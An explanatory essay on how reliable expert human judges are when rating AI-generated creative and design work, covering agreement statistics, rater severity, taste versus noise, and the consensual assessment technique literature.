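# How reliable are expert human judges of AI creative and design work?

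## What it means for a judge to be reliable

Expert judgment is the main way to measure how well AI systems do creative and design work. A program can check whether code runs or a proof holds, but no automatic test can settle whether a logo, a short story or a product video is good. Researchers therefore ask professionals, such as designers, writers or editors, to score a deliverable (a finished piece of work handed over for judgment), pass or fail it, or say which of two they prefer. Their verdicts become the benchmark's ground truth, the answers it treats as correct. Psychologists who build tests evaluate such scores for reliability and validity. A score is reliable to the extent that other judges, or the same judges on another day, would give the same score. It is valid to the extent that it measures what people use it to measure.

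Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026), in *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, asked members of Contra, a network of independent creative professionals, to rate AI-made images, videos and web pages on scales from 1 to 5. One advertising image, made by the model Flux-2-Pro, received scores from 2 to 5 for usability and from 1 to 4 for visual appeal. One reviewer thought it "editorial and stylish", like luxury fashion photography, while another found it "super heavy" and cheap-looking. Reviewers could agree, however. When a different model answered the same brief, every reviewer gave its image the same score for following the brief.

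If one reviewer gives a picture a 1 and another gives it a 4, we can't tell from the scores alone why they differ. The reviewer who gave the 1 may be a harsh marker who gives most things a 1 or a 2. Or they may be an ordinary marker who consistently dislikes that kind of photography. Or the time of day or the previous image may have affected the score, and the same reviewer would have given the picture a 3 the next morning.

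### Four sources of variation

Write $x_{ijo}$ for the score that judge $j$ gives to work $i$ on occasion $o$. The usual way to break it up is

$$x_{ijo} = \mu + w_i + s_j + t_{ij} + e_{ijo}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and $w_i$ is how far above or below it the judges as a group rate work $i$. The term $s_j$ is the severity of judge $j$, which shifts all of that judge's scores by the same amount. Taste, $t_{ij}$, is judge $j$'s stable liking or dislike for work $i$. The remainder is occasion noise, $e_{ijo}$, which changes from one sitting to the next. If the terms vary independently, their variances add up to the total variance of the scores, and we can ask what share each contributes. Most benchmarks are meant to measure only $w_i$.

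In *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), two industry experts and two doctoral researchers scored product design proposals from 148 three-person teams, most of which had help from a language model. The harshest rater's average score was 3.05 and the most lenient rater's was 5.36. In the study's statistical model, differences between raters had a variance of 1.089, differences between teams and between proposals had a combined variance of 0.292, and the remaining variance was 0.629. Severity therefore accounted for about 54% of the variance, the quality of the work for about 15%, and taste and occasion noise for the other 31%. These percentages are rough because four raters are too few to estimate precisely how much raters in general differ in severity, and because the model had already removed the average differences between experimental conditions. Even so, a single score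 from one of these raters depended more on who gave it than on the quality of the proposal.

A harsh rater can distort comparisons when an organiser divides the works among raters. All four raters scored essentially all the proposals, so a harsh rater lowered every team's scores alike and the teams could still be compared. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), reviewers scored recordings of an AI agent's interviews in fortnightly batches. The batch alone explained 1.4% of the variance in scores, while the batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%. Anyone who compared two fortnights without checking who had reviewed them could easily have mistaken a change of reviewers for a change in the agent.

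The simplest repair is to subtract each judge's own average. A more careful one is the many-facet Rasch model, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends for tests in which people work with AI:

$$\log \frac{P_{k}}{P_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - \lambda - \tau_k$$

The left side is the log-odds that a judge awards category $k$ rather than the category below it. The right side contains the person's ability, $\theta$, the task's difficulty, $\delta$, the judge's severity, $\lambda$, and the height of the step up to category $k$, $\tau_k$. Both repairs treat a judge's severity as a single number, but it often varies. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, the gap between two reviewers ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations from batch to batch. The gap also depended on the quality being judged, which makes it close to a difference in taste. It was 1.40 standard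 deviations for the agent's response delays and 0.13 for the structure of the conversation.

### Why one round cannot separate taste from noise

Suppose judge A gives two posters a 5 and a 3, and judge B gives them a 3 and a 5. Both judges average 4, so neither is more severe, and both posters average 4, so neither is better. All of the disagreement is therefore in $t_{ij} + e_{ijo}$. A may like bold colour and B may like white space, in which case each would repeat the same scores for years. Or both may have been guessing. Either explanation would produce the same four scores. Adding more judges or posters wouldn't separate the two terms, because each judge would still score each poster only once, and only the sum of the terms would be observed. This is why Huang and colleagues' 0.629 can't be broken down further.

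A second round supplies what is missing. Once severity is out of the way, the scores that two different judges give to the same work covary only through $w_i$, while the scores that one judge gives to it on two occasions covary through $w_i$ and $t_{ij}$. In symbols:

$$\text{between judges: } \sigma^2_w \qquad \text{within one judge: } \sigma^2_w + \sigma^2_t$$

Subtracting the agreement between judges from judges' agreement with themselves gives the share of variance due to taste, and the share that self-agreement leaves unexplained is occasion noise. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) reports both kinds of agreement. Six annotators judged some of their images of events again after five months. Their rank correlation with their own earlier answers was 0.788, compared with 0.673 between different annotators. Read loosely as shares of variance,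 these figures suggest about two thirds common ground, a tenth stable personal difference and a fifth noise. The annotators were answering a fairly factual question, so these proportions should not be applied to designers judging advertisements.

Repeat judging has a difficulty of its own, which is that people remember what they said. Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli (2023), in *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*, measured the problem in lay participants. Fifty-one people rated the beauty of 75 images, each of which carried a short personal name such as Liv or Fred. They later rated the images again, and in a separate block they rated them from the name alone, with no image on the screen. If memory and fresh perception combine in the best possible way, their precisions (one over the variance) add up, and so the variance of a judgment free of memory follows by subtraction:

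$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2_{\text{fresh}}} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}} - \frac{1}{\sigma^2_{\text{memory}}}$$

Across the seven experiments, memory accounted for half the measured variance when people rated a single image repeatedly, but changed the variance by only about 10% when the set had nine or more images. Retesting judges on a reasonably large and varied set of works is therefore sound, though it is rare in AI evaluation.

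Without a retest, there is still some indirect evidence. In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) had 20 professional designers each compare the same 600 pairs of AI-generated app screens. A model predicted a designer's choices better when it was trained on that designer's choices alone than when it was trained on everyone's, although the pooled set was 20 times larger. Some of the disagreement between designers must therefore have been systematic, because random disagreement would have given the model no personal preferences to learn. But Peng and colleagues designed the task to take about 90 minutes, so the result can't distinguish a designer's lasting taste from a mood that lasted an afternoon.

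Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, found much the same with experts who scored AI-written product ideas. A language model matched an expert better when it saw examples of that expert's past scores than when it saw other experts' scores. Copying the expert's severity could by itself produce this result, but Hirota and colleagues also used a measure that removes severity, the overlap between the ideas that the model and the expert each scored above their own median. Overlap was higher with the expert's own examples on five of six criteria, including technical validity (0.714 against 0.594).

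How much judges' personal taste affects their ratings also depends on what they are asked and how they can answer. In *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces*, observers mostly agreed on how masculine a face was but mostly differed on how trustworthy it was, and the shared part of their judgments was larger when they answered yes or no. In a benchmark, the same judges looking at the same screen will agree more on whether the text is legible than on whether the design is good.

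### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of works on which two judges give the same verdict. For a larger panel, it is the average across all pairs of judges. The designers in Peng and colleagues' study picked the same screen in 62.4% of cases. Raw agreement does not correct for chance. Two people tossing coins would match half the time, and where nearly every deliverable fails, two judges will nearly always agree, whatever their skill.

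Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement that the judges' overall habits would produce by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

To find $p_e$, the agreement expected by chance, one multiplies the two judges' rates of giving each verdict, then adds the products. In a choice between two screens where each side wins about half the time, $p_e$ is 0.5. The designers' raw agreement of 0.624 then gives a chance-corrected agreement of (0.624 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.248, about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

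Plain kappa counts a near miss as a full disagreement. When the same designers could answer "better" or "much better" for either side, raw agreement fell to 0.386 and kappa to 0.114, because "better" and "much better" for the same screen counted as different answers. Much of this disagreement came from differences in how often designers chose the strong options. Some used them in fewer than 1% of their answers, and one used them in 94%.

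Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between two scores for the same work, and $D_e$ is the average distance between two scores drawn from the whole data set regardless of work. Alpha can be calculated with any number of judges and with missing scores. It also requires a rule for measuring the distance between scores, and is hard to interpret without knowing that rule. For four-way choices between app screens like those just described, *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.104 when any two different answers are treated as equally far apart and 0.265 when the order of the answers counts.

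Alpha also does not separate differences in raters' severity from real disagreement about the works. For the creativity scores of Huang and colleagues it was 0.033, which looks like chance, although the raters put the teams in a moderately similar order (their scores correlated at 0.35 to 0.55). Two scores for the same proposal always come from different raters, so their difference always includes the gap in severity, whereas two scores from the whole pool sometimes come from the same rater and then include no such gap. When severity gaps are this wide, $D_o$ rises nearly to the level of $D_e$ and alpha falls close to zero. It can even fall below zero, as it did for the appropriateness scores.

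Kendall's W goes to the other extreme and uses ranks only. Each of $m$ judges ranks $n$ works. One adds up the ranks that each work received, and $S$ is the sum of the squared deviations of those totals from their mean:

$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

Kendall's W is 1 when all the judges give the same ranking. It ignores differences in the judges' severity and the size of the gaps between works. Random rankings by $m$ judges give an average W of $1/m$, so small panels seem to agree more than they do. Hopkins and colleagues report that W for advertising images rose from 0.345 for first ideas to 0.549 for final corrections. They used five judges per domain, so random rankings would average 0.2. The average rank correlation between two judges is $(mW - 1)/(m - 1)$, or about 0.18 and 0.44 for these two stages.

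Ignoring a judge's severity is harmless when the only question is which work is best, but not when work must reach a pass mark. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared AI models that graded student essays in place of human judges. The models' scores all correlated with the human scores to a similar degree, between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average marks differed by up to 219 points on a scale of 1,000, a difference that correlation doesn't measure.

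The intraclass correlation states reliability directly as a share of variance. It comes in two versions:

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma^2_w}{\sigma^2_w + \sigma^2_{t+e}} \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{absolute}} = \frac{\sigma^2_w}{\sigma^2_w + \sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_{t+e}}$$

The consistency version of the intraclass correlation (ICC) suits rankings because it ignores differences in how severe judges are, while the absolute version suits pass marks. Huang and colleagues' variances give about 0.32 for consistency and 0.15 for absolute agreement, so readers may misjudge reliability by a factor of two if a paper reports an ICC without naming the version. Neither version can separate taste from noise if there was only one round of judging.

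Every chance-corrected measure also depends on how much the works differ. The same judges will show high reliability on a mix of student and award-winning work and low reliability on works of similar quality, because $\sigma^2_w$ shrinks while the judges' noise does not. This may have happened with the landing pages in Hopkins and colleagues' study. At the first stage, the evaluators agreed fairly well in ranking the four models' pages (W = 0.484), but within the pages of any single model, alpha lay between −0.06 and 0.08. They probably agreed mostly on which model was better, which left little to agree on when comparing pages from the same model.

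### What a larger panel adds

Averaging over judges cancels part of what is peculiar to each of them. If $\rho_1$ is the reliability of a single judge, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of $k$ judges:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho_1}{1 + (k-1)\rho_1}$$

Suppose the variance is 30 for the works and 60 for taste and noise together, and every judge scores every work, so differences in severity cancel out. A single judge then has a reliability of 30 / (30 + 60) = 0.33. Averaging over three judges divides the 60 by three, which raises reliability to 30 / (30 + 20) = 0.60. Ten judges raise it to 30 / (30 + 6) = 0.83, and reaching 0.90 takes 18. The formula also matches the result from a real panel. In Huang and colleagues' data, the single-rater reliability for absolute agreement is 0.176, from which the formula predicts the 0.461 they report for all four raters. They would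 have needed 19 raters to reach 0.80.

A panel's scores can be reliable even when its individual judges agree only weakly. Twenty judges whose scores correlate at only 0.2 have a panel reliability of 0.83, and a reader who sees only the 0.83 may think the judges agreed closely. Cronbach's alpha, which is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha, measures this kind of panel reliability. *Judge response theory?* criticises creativity researchers for relying on it when they use the consensual assessment technique, their standard method of rating products by expert panel.

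The formula also treats individual taste as noise. Averaging removes taste and random error at the same rate, leaving the typical preference of judges of this kind. That is the right measure for a company that wants to know how designers in general will receive a design, but a client who needs to please one art director would do better to use that person's past choices.

Adding tasks, like adding judges, can make a score more reliable when the aim is to measure a writer or an AI system rather than one piece of work, because each task is another sample of its ability. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), two human raters scoring two essay tasks reached a reliability of 0.81, and the figure rose as the number of tasks increased. A benchmark with ten judges and three briefs might therefore have been more reliable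 with fewer judges and more briefs.

### Reliable and wrong

A bathroom scale that reads four kilos too high every morning is reliable, because its error is consistent. Detecting that error requires a criterion, which is an outside measure of what matters. Concurrent validity is agreement with a criterion available at the same time, such as whether the panel passes the deliverables that a client accepts. Predictive validity is agreement with later success, such as whether the ideas that experts rated highly turn out better once carried out.

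Low reliability limits validity. The correlation one observes between a score and a criterion is the true correlation shrunk by the unreliability of both:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_{\text{score}}\,\rho_{\text{criterion}}}$$

So even with a flawless criterion, the single judge's scores in the worked example could not correlate with it above 0.58, and the panel of ten's could not correlate above 0.91. Highly reliable scores can still correlate poorly with the criterion, because judges can share a bias. Suppose that of the variance of 30 between works, only 10 reflects what the client cares about, and 20 reflects a fashion that all the judges learned at the same schools. The panel of ten still has a reliability of 0.83, but its scores correlate at only 0.53 with what the client cares about. Adding more judges with the same training could not raise that correlation above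 0.58. No agreement statistic can detect a bias that all the judges share, because it counts as part of $w_i$.

INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* describes how Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura tested AI-made images in a real Instagram campaign. Their system could outperform both human designers' images and those from another AI model optimised for aesthetics alone. Looking good and performing well in a campaign are evidently different targets. Which one a panel should track depends on how the scores will be used, and good design involves more than getting clicks.

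Huang and colleagues varied when teams could consult a language model. The four human raters barely agreed on scores, with an alpha near zero, but all four scored teams with early access above teams with late access. Scores from a panel of ten language models were internally consistent and showed that access to AI helped, but they did not show the disadvantage of getting it late. If the human verdict is the criterion, the panel was wrong about timing despite its consistency. The timing effect is not certain, however, because its p-value of 0.018 rises to 0.107 under the strictest correction for the study's eight comparisons. Still, the case shows that raters can agree poorly on scores and reach the same answer to a comparison, because differences in their severity cancel out and the remaining noise averages away over many teams.

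### Error or plurality

So far we have assumed that each work has one value, $w_i$, and that departures from it should be removed. Researchers who collect human labels for machine learning have debated this assumption for years.

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene gave the error view its classic form in 1979. Their model assumes that each item has one true class, which nobody observes, and that each judge has some probability of mistaking any given class for another, such as answering "good" when the truth is "bad". The procedure starts with a rough guess at the true classes, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each judge's error rates. It then uses those rates to re-estimate the probability of each class for each item, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Judges who often disagree with the consensus end up with high error rates and little influence. This is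 sensible for reading X-rays, but for judging posters it would treat a good designer with unusual taste as incompetent, because the model assumes each item has only one right answer.

On the plurality view, some disagreement is information about the works or the people judging them. CrowdTruth, a framework for collecting labels from crowds, treats disagreement partly as a sign that the item is unclear. Perspectivist annotation goes further and keeps each person's labels, because people can hold different and equally legitimate views. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) distinguishes plausible variation from error, such as a slip of attention, and avoids the word "disagreement" because it suggests that the views cannot all be right. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) adds that annotators differ consistently in the labels they favour and in how they write their explanations.

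Hopkins and colleagues write that professional disagreement about creative work "reflects genuine differences in taste, not measurement error". They found that evaluators agreed more on whether an output followed the brief than on its visual appeal, and that evaluators' comments often gave personal preference as the reason for a choice. Both findings fit the claim, but they don't establish how much of the disagreement is taste. A person can give a sincere reason for a choice and still choose differently a week later. In the procedure the paper describes, each evaluator judged each set of outputs only once, so the results can't show how often that would happen.

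Hirota and colleagues base their argument for plurality on a different pattern. Their experts' alphas on exact scores were often near zero, but the experts overlapped more when each picked out the ideas above their own median. This comparison makes the overlap look stronger than it is. Overlap is the number of ideas both experts chose divided by the number either chose, so two people who each picked half the ideas at random would score about a third, while their alpha would be zero. The test with personal scoring histories is better evidence of stable differences, because it evaluated both kinds of automated grader with the same measure.

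Some disagreement comes from the rating form rather than from error or differences in taste. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) models each rater as having a stable set of answers they find acceptable, which may include more than one. If the form allows only one answer, two designers who both consider two layouts equally fit for use can choose differently in a pairwise comparison, even though they hold the same opinion. A "no preference" option would let them record that opinion, but Peng and colleagues deliberately left it out to draw out even slight preferences.

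## Expert panels in creativity research

Creativity researchers had to decide whose judgment counts long before AI benchmarks existed. In the late 1970s the social psychologist Teresa Amabile wanted to know how people's surroundings affect the creativity of what they make. The tests of the time treated creativity as a lasting trait and aimed to bring out differences between people, but Amabile needed a task that kept those differences small. So she asked people to make something simple, such as a paper collage, and had a panel rate the results. She published the method in 1982 as the consensual assessment technique, and many creativity researchers now call it the gold standard.

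The technique rests on the definition that a product is "creative to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree that it is creative", where appropriate observers are people who know the field. Amabile also had a more ordinary definition, on which a creative product is a novel and appropriate response to an open-ended task. She used that definition to build theory and did not show it to the judges.

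### How the technique works

*Consensual Assessment* (Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller, 2011) describes a procedure in which the task must allow different responses without requiring much special skill. In the collage task, participants get cardboard, glue and coloured paper in various shapes, and have about 15 minutes to make a design that "makes them feel silly". Almost anyone can do this, so training has little effect on the results and the effect of the surroundings is easier to see.

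About ten judges, usually artists or art students, then rate the collages. Amabile at first called such judges experts, but she and her colleagues later relaxed the requirement for expertise. Judges need enough experience to have formed their own sense of what is good in the field, and they should all have roughly the same amount. They do not need to have produced admired work themselves.

In the Consensual Assessment Technique, judges work alone, without training or criteria. Many earlier researchers gave judges a definition of creativity or taught them to agree, so the judges' agreement might show only that the teaching had worked. Judges may not know why they find one piece more creative than another, but Jeffries (2012) explains in *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique* that their agreement is enough. If they conferred, one judge could persuade the others, and the researcher would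 then count the same opinion several times.

Judges rate the works against each other, not against the best work in the field. If they compared collages made in fifteen minutes with museum pieces, nearly every score would be at the bottom of the scale. But relative scores have no meaning outside the batch. Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009), in *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, note that researchers can partly address this by including the same few works in several batches. Without shared works, top scores for an AI system's logos show only that the panel preferred them to the other logos in the batch.

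Each judge also sees the works in a different random order. Judges may grow stricter as they tire, or mark a work down because it follows a very good one. If they all saw the works in the same order, these effects would lower the same works' scores for every judge and look like agreement.

When researchers use a new task, they also ask the judges to rate technical quality and aesthetic appeal, to check that the creativity ratings don't just measure skill or likeability. Hennessey and colleagues report that the technical quality of collages was usually unrelated to their creativity. But Jeffries (2015), in *A CAT with caveats*, points out that some of Amabile's own 1982 results had correlations as high as 0.77 between creativity and technical quality.

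To compute agreement, Amabile took the average correlation between pairs of judges and put it into the Spearman-Brown formula. Most researchers now use Cronbach's alpha, which gives a very similar figure. If the result is 0.70 or more, they average the judges' ratings of each work and use the averages from then on. Both figures ignore differences in severity. Solving the formula for a single judge gives

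$$\rho_1 = \frac{\rho_k}{k - (k-1)\rho_k}$$

where $\rho_k$ is the reliability of a panel of $k$ judges. For ten judges who only just reach the threshold, this is 0.70 / (10 − 6.3), or 0.19. A panel can therefore pass even if the scores of two typical members barely correlate.

### Agreement as proof of validity

Hennessey and colleagues write that agreement between judges is, by definition, "equivalent to construct validity", meaning that it shows the scores measure creativity. If appropriate judges independently agree that a product is highly creative, researchers must accept that it is. But judges can also agree because they share a prejudice. Under Amabile's definition, a prejudice shared by all appropriate judges would count as part of creativity.

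Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, defend the technique by arguing that its validity comes from the judges' expertise and not from their agreement alone. Laypeople might agree that *Twilight* was the best film of the millennium, they write, but that would establish nothing about the film. On their account, the experts in a field decide together what is creative in it, as a Nobel or Pulitzer committee does, and only other experts can overrule them. Kaufman and Baer accept that the verdict may change with time, and that experts may fail to recognise work that overturns the rules they learned.

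This is a good answer if the question is how a field regards a piece of work, because the opinion of the field's experts is then what one wants to know. The main worry is whether ten of them represent the rest. It is a poorer answer if the scores are meant to show that a client will accept a design or that the public will like it. Kaufman and Baer allow for this too, suggesting that the People's Choice Awards might predict a film's earnings better than the Academy Awards. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, are more cautious. They describe the judges' expertise as a source of face validity, meaning that it makes sense to trust such people, but add that experts may still apply the wrong standards, misunderstand the instructions or have an agenda.

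The definition also gives no answer when experts disagree. Kaufman and Baer describe a 2001 study by Hickey in which several groups rated children's musical compositions. The three composers did not agree, so Hickey could not use their ratings. Music theorists and three kinds of music teacher did agree, both within and between groups. Three composers are too few to show much about composers in general, but the definition gives researchers a reason to set aside panels that disagree. If they do this routinely, published studies will make experts look more united than they are.

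Beliefs about who made a work can also shift a whole panel's scores in the same direction. In a 1994 experiment that Hennessey and colleagues describe, undergraduates rated collages by children and by adults. One group learned the makers' real ages, another received the ages reversed, and a third learned nothing about age. Both groups with age information, true or false, rated the children's collages as more creative than the third group did. Agreement within each group was good, so nobody could have detected the effect from the reliability figures. If judges know or guess that a work came from an AI system, their scores could shift together in the same way.

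Some evidence comes from outside the panel. Hennessey and colleagues report that supervisors' ratings of employees correlate with objective measures such as the number of inventions the employees disclose. Comparing ratings with objective measures is the right kind of test, but rating a known colleague is quite a different task from judging anonymous collages. Most such studies also use only one supervisor per employee, so there is no way to check whether raters agree.

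### Who counts as an expert

If validity comes from expertise, it matters who has enough of it. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues tested this in 2008 with 205 poems by college students, who had ten minutes to write a "SciFaiku", a haiku on a science-fiction theme. Ten published poets and 106 other students rated the poems for creativity. The researchers asked judges to read every poem twice, first to sort the poems into low, medium and high groups, and then to score them from 1 to 6 with roughly equal numbers at each level.

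The poets agreed with each other more than the students did. The students had a higher alpha (0.935, against 0.832 for the poets) only because their panel was larger. One poet's ratings had a reliability of about 0.33 and one student's about 0.12. Ten students would have reached only 0.575, and by the Spearman-Brown formula it would take about 37 to match the reliability of the ten poets.

Even then, the students would have been measuring something different from the poets. The two panels' average ratings correlated at only 0.216. Both averages were reliable, so noise can't explain the low correlation, and correcting for unreliability raises it only to about 0.24. The students shared a standard that was largely different from the poets'. This is the clearest case in this literature of a reliable panel that fails the technique's own test of validity, and the failure is visible only if poets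 have already been chosen as the appropriate observers.

Kaufman and colleagues also concluded that the poets were harsher, with an average rating of 3.09 against the students' 4.47. That result is doubtful because the two groups probably used different scales. The students' highest average for any poem was 6.88, which is impossible on a scale that stops at 6. A difference in scale would not affect the correlation.

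Short stories gave a different result. Kaufman, Baer and Cole had ten published writers and 106 students rate 203 stories that other students had written in ten minutes. The experts' and novices' average ratings correlated at 0.71, or about 0.77 after correction for unreliability. The writers agreed with each other much more than the poets had, with an alpha of 0.924 and a single-judge reliability of about 0.55. A single student's reliability was still only about 0.10.

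Kaufman, Baer and Cole suggest that novices' judgments are closer to experts' for fiction than for poetry because more people read fiction. This is plausible, but two kinds of writing are not enough to establish it. A three-line poem about science fiction also gives a judge much less to evaluate than a story does, which may help explain why even the poets agreed with one another less than the fiction writers did.

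In *Furious Activity vs. Understanding* (2013), Kaufman, Baer and colleagues had the same stories rated by 41 "quasi-experts", people with some experience of a field but no standing in it. Twelve were students involved in creativity research, nine were English teachers, and the rest were training to teach. Their combined ratings correlated at 0.89 with the writers'. The correlation was 0.91 for the creativity students, 0.86 for the English teachers and 0.77 for the future English teachers, so more training in literature did not reliably bring people's ratings closer to the writers'. Novices in panels of ordinary size agreed with the writers much less. Across 100 random panels of ten novices, the correlation averaged 0.56 and ranged from 0.22 to 0.76, so a researcher who used only one such panel could have found either weak or strong agreement with the experts.

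The same article includes a study in which 15 professional engineers, 31 first-year engineering students and 274 psychology students rated five mousetraps. The engineering students' ratings of overall creativity correlated at 0.52 with the engineers' and at 0.96 with the psychology students'. Kaufman and colleagues conclude that engineering demands more expertise of its judges than fiction does. But with only five mousetraps, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.52 runs from about −0.67 to 0.96, so these data can hardly support a comparison between fields. The first-year engineering students also may not have been much more expert than the psychology students.

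Film offers far more works to rate. Kaufman and Baer report research by Jonathan Plucker and colleagues, who compared professional critics' ratings with those on IMDb, a website where anyone can score a film, and then with those of 129 college students who rated 680 films. Critics' ratings correlated at 0.43 with students' and 0.72 with IMDb users', while IMDb users' and students' ratings correlated at 0.65. The IMDb users' middle position is consistent with expertise being a matter of degree, but also with the site having a mix of film buffs and ordinary viewers. Some of the agreement may also come from critics' influence, because people can read reviews before rating a film, which the consensual technique would forbid.

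Panels of well-qualified judges can rank the same work somewhat differently, even when a researcher could defend choosing any of them. Kaufman and Baer describe earlier work in which creative writers, psychologists who study creativity and schoolteachers rated 27 stories and 28 poems. On the stories, the psychologists and teachers agreed closely (0.90) but less well with the writers (0.67 and 0.69). On the poems, the psychologists agreed with the writers more (0.87) than the teachers did (0.73).

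More expertise does not always make someone a better judge. Hennessey and colleagues cite an experiment by Mark Runco and colleagues in which college students each made three artworks. The students and their peers saw significant differences in creativity between the three pieces, but professional artists did not. The test was weak because it included only three artists, but people used to much better work may well see little difference between one beginner's pieces. Kaufman and Baer therefore recommend judges who know the kind of work they are rating. For example, a science teacher may judge a school science fair better than a Nobel laureate.

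Experts are scarce and expensive, so researchers have also tried to train substitutes. Stephen Dollinger and Michael Shafran showed 16 drawings, with experts' ratings, to five people with a background in psychology. The five then rated 20 new drawings, and their ratings of overall creativity correlated at 0.90 with those of five artists. The study had no untrained group, so we can't tell how much the training helped. Training of this kind can only reproduce the original experts' judgments, including their mistakes, and the same is true of an automated grader trained on expert scores.

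### Graphic design

Most of this research concerns collages, poems and stories by students. Graphic design is closer to the work on which companies now test AI systems, but when Jeffries searched 30 years of studies that used the technique, he found only two in design journals. He then ran two pilot studies with tasks from design teaching. The panel's reliability was 0.56 for a T-shirt graphic on the theme of hands and 0.69 for a task in which the designer picks a word and conveys its meaning through the lettering. Both fell short of 0.70. On the lettering task, less experienced judges agreed with one another more than the experts did, but they ranked the works differently from the experts and gave different reasons.

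Jeffries suspected that the problem lay as much in the materials as in the judges. The T-shirt designs came from beginners on an introductory course. Some were pencil sketches and others finished computer artwork, and only some included words. Judges also seemed to differ over how far a rough drawing should count against a good idea. The lettering, by contrast, came from designers' websites, where people show their best work, so most of it was good and differed little in quality.

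For the main study, Jeffries removed as many of these difficulties as he could. He kept the lettering task and replaced the T-shirts with an image task, in which students put two pictures side by side to make an interesting comparison, such as the veins of a leaf beside a road map. He used teachers' existing creativity marks to choose 30 works from each task, five at each of six levels from poor to excellent. Sixteen professional graphic designers, with an average of 17 years' experience, rated the works. For each task, half the designers received ordinary instructions and half were told to judge only creativity and disregard technical execution and aesthetic appeal.

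This time every panel of eight passed. Under the ordinary instructions, reliability was 0.73 for lettering and 0.75 for images, and it rose to 0.82 and 0.80 when the judges were told to disregard execution. For a single designer, reliability would be about 0.25 and 0.27, rising to 0.36 and 0.33. So even though Jeffries had picked works that covered the whole range of quality, one experienced professional's scores mostly reflected something other than the panel's common view. A wide range of quality makes agreement easier, and a benchmark that compares the best current AI systems will usually have a narrower one.

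The new instruction seems to have mattered more for images than for lettering. For lettering, the two groups of designers' average ratings correlated at 0.82, which is as high as the panels' reliability allows, so the groups in effect ranked the works in the same order despite their different instructions. For images, the correlation was 0.62, or about 0.80 after correcting for unreliability, so the groups were judging partly different things.

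Jeffries attaches most weight to another comparison. The same 30 students had made both kinds of work, and if the ratings captured a general talent for design, students who did well in one task should tend to do well in the other. Students' scores on the two tasks correlated at 0.43 when judges were told to disregard execution and at 0.11 when they were not. Jeffries takes this as a reason to include the instruction in future studies. The instruction is easy to add, but 30 students give only a rough estimate of its effect. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.08 to 0.68 with the instruction and from −0.26 to 0.45 without it. It is also not obvious that a client would want execution left out, and an instruction that makes judges agree better by narrowing the question may make their ratings less useful.

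### Panel size and inconsistent procedure

Converting the published figures to single-judge reliability changes which panels look good.

| Works | Judges | Panel reliability | One judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 205 poems | 10 poets | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 205 poems | 106 students | 0.94 | 0.12 |
| 203 stories | 10 writers | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| 203 stories | 41 quasi-experts | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| 203 stories | 106 students | 0.93 | 0.10 |
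| 5 mousetraps | 15 engineers | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| 5 mousetraps | 31 engineering students | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| 5 mousetraps | 274 psychology students | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| 30 lettering designs | 8 designers, ordinary instructions | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| 30 lettering designs | 8 designers, told to disregard execution | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| 30 image pairs | 8 designers, ordinary instructions | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 30 image pairs | 8 designers, told to disregard execution | 0.80 | 0.33 |

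The psychology students have the highest reliability as a panel but nearly the lowest as individuals. The expert figures, mostly between a quarter and a half, are also a useful baseline for AI evaluation. Single judges agreed at roughly the same level in Huang and colleagues' study of proposals written with AI help, and on the AI-made advertising images in *The Human Creativity Benchmark*. The works differ too much for an exact comparison, but experts seem to disagree about AI-assisted work roughly as much as about work by people.

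Cseh and Jeffries (2019), in *A Scattered CAT*, argue that researchers apply the consensual assessment technique so differently that their results are hard to compare. One team had two judges rate 439 engineering designs, while another had 134 members of the public rate two mobile phones. Rating scales range from three to ten points, and researchers often don't explain their choice. In one data set each judge seems to have made more than 3,500 ratings, although nobody has established how many works a person can keep in mind well enough to compare them. Some researchers train their judges or let them discuss the works beforehand, which the original rules forbid. Others do not report whether they told judges to rate the works against each other.

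The statistics also vary. Researchers usually use Cronbach's alpha, but many who use an intraclass correlation do not specify which version. Hennessey and colleagues also complain that organisational researchers commonly have a single supervisor do all the rating, even though the technique depends on agreement among independent judges.

A larger panel's average rating is more reliable, but a reliability of 0.70 does not by itself show that the judges agree with one another. A panel of two needs a single-judge reliability of 0.54 to reach 0.70, a panel of ten needs 0.19, and a panel of 106 needs only 0.02. Cseh and Jeffries warn that using more than ten judges may inflate consensus and compare this to a false positive in a statistical test, which is not quite right because the added reliability is real. Researchers could avoid the confusion by always reporting the number of judges and the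 single-judge reliability.

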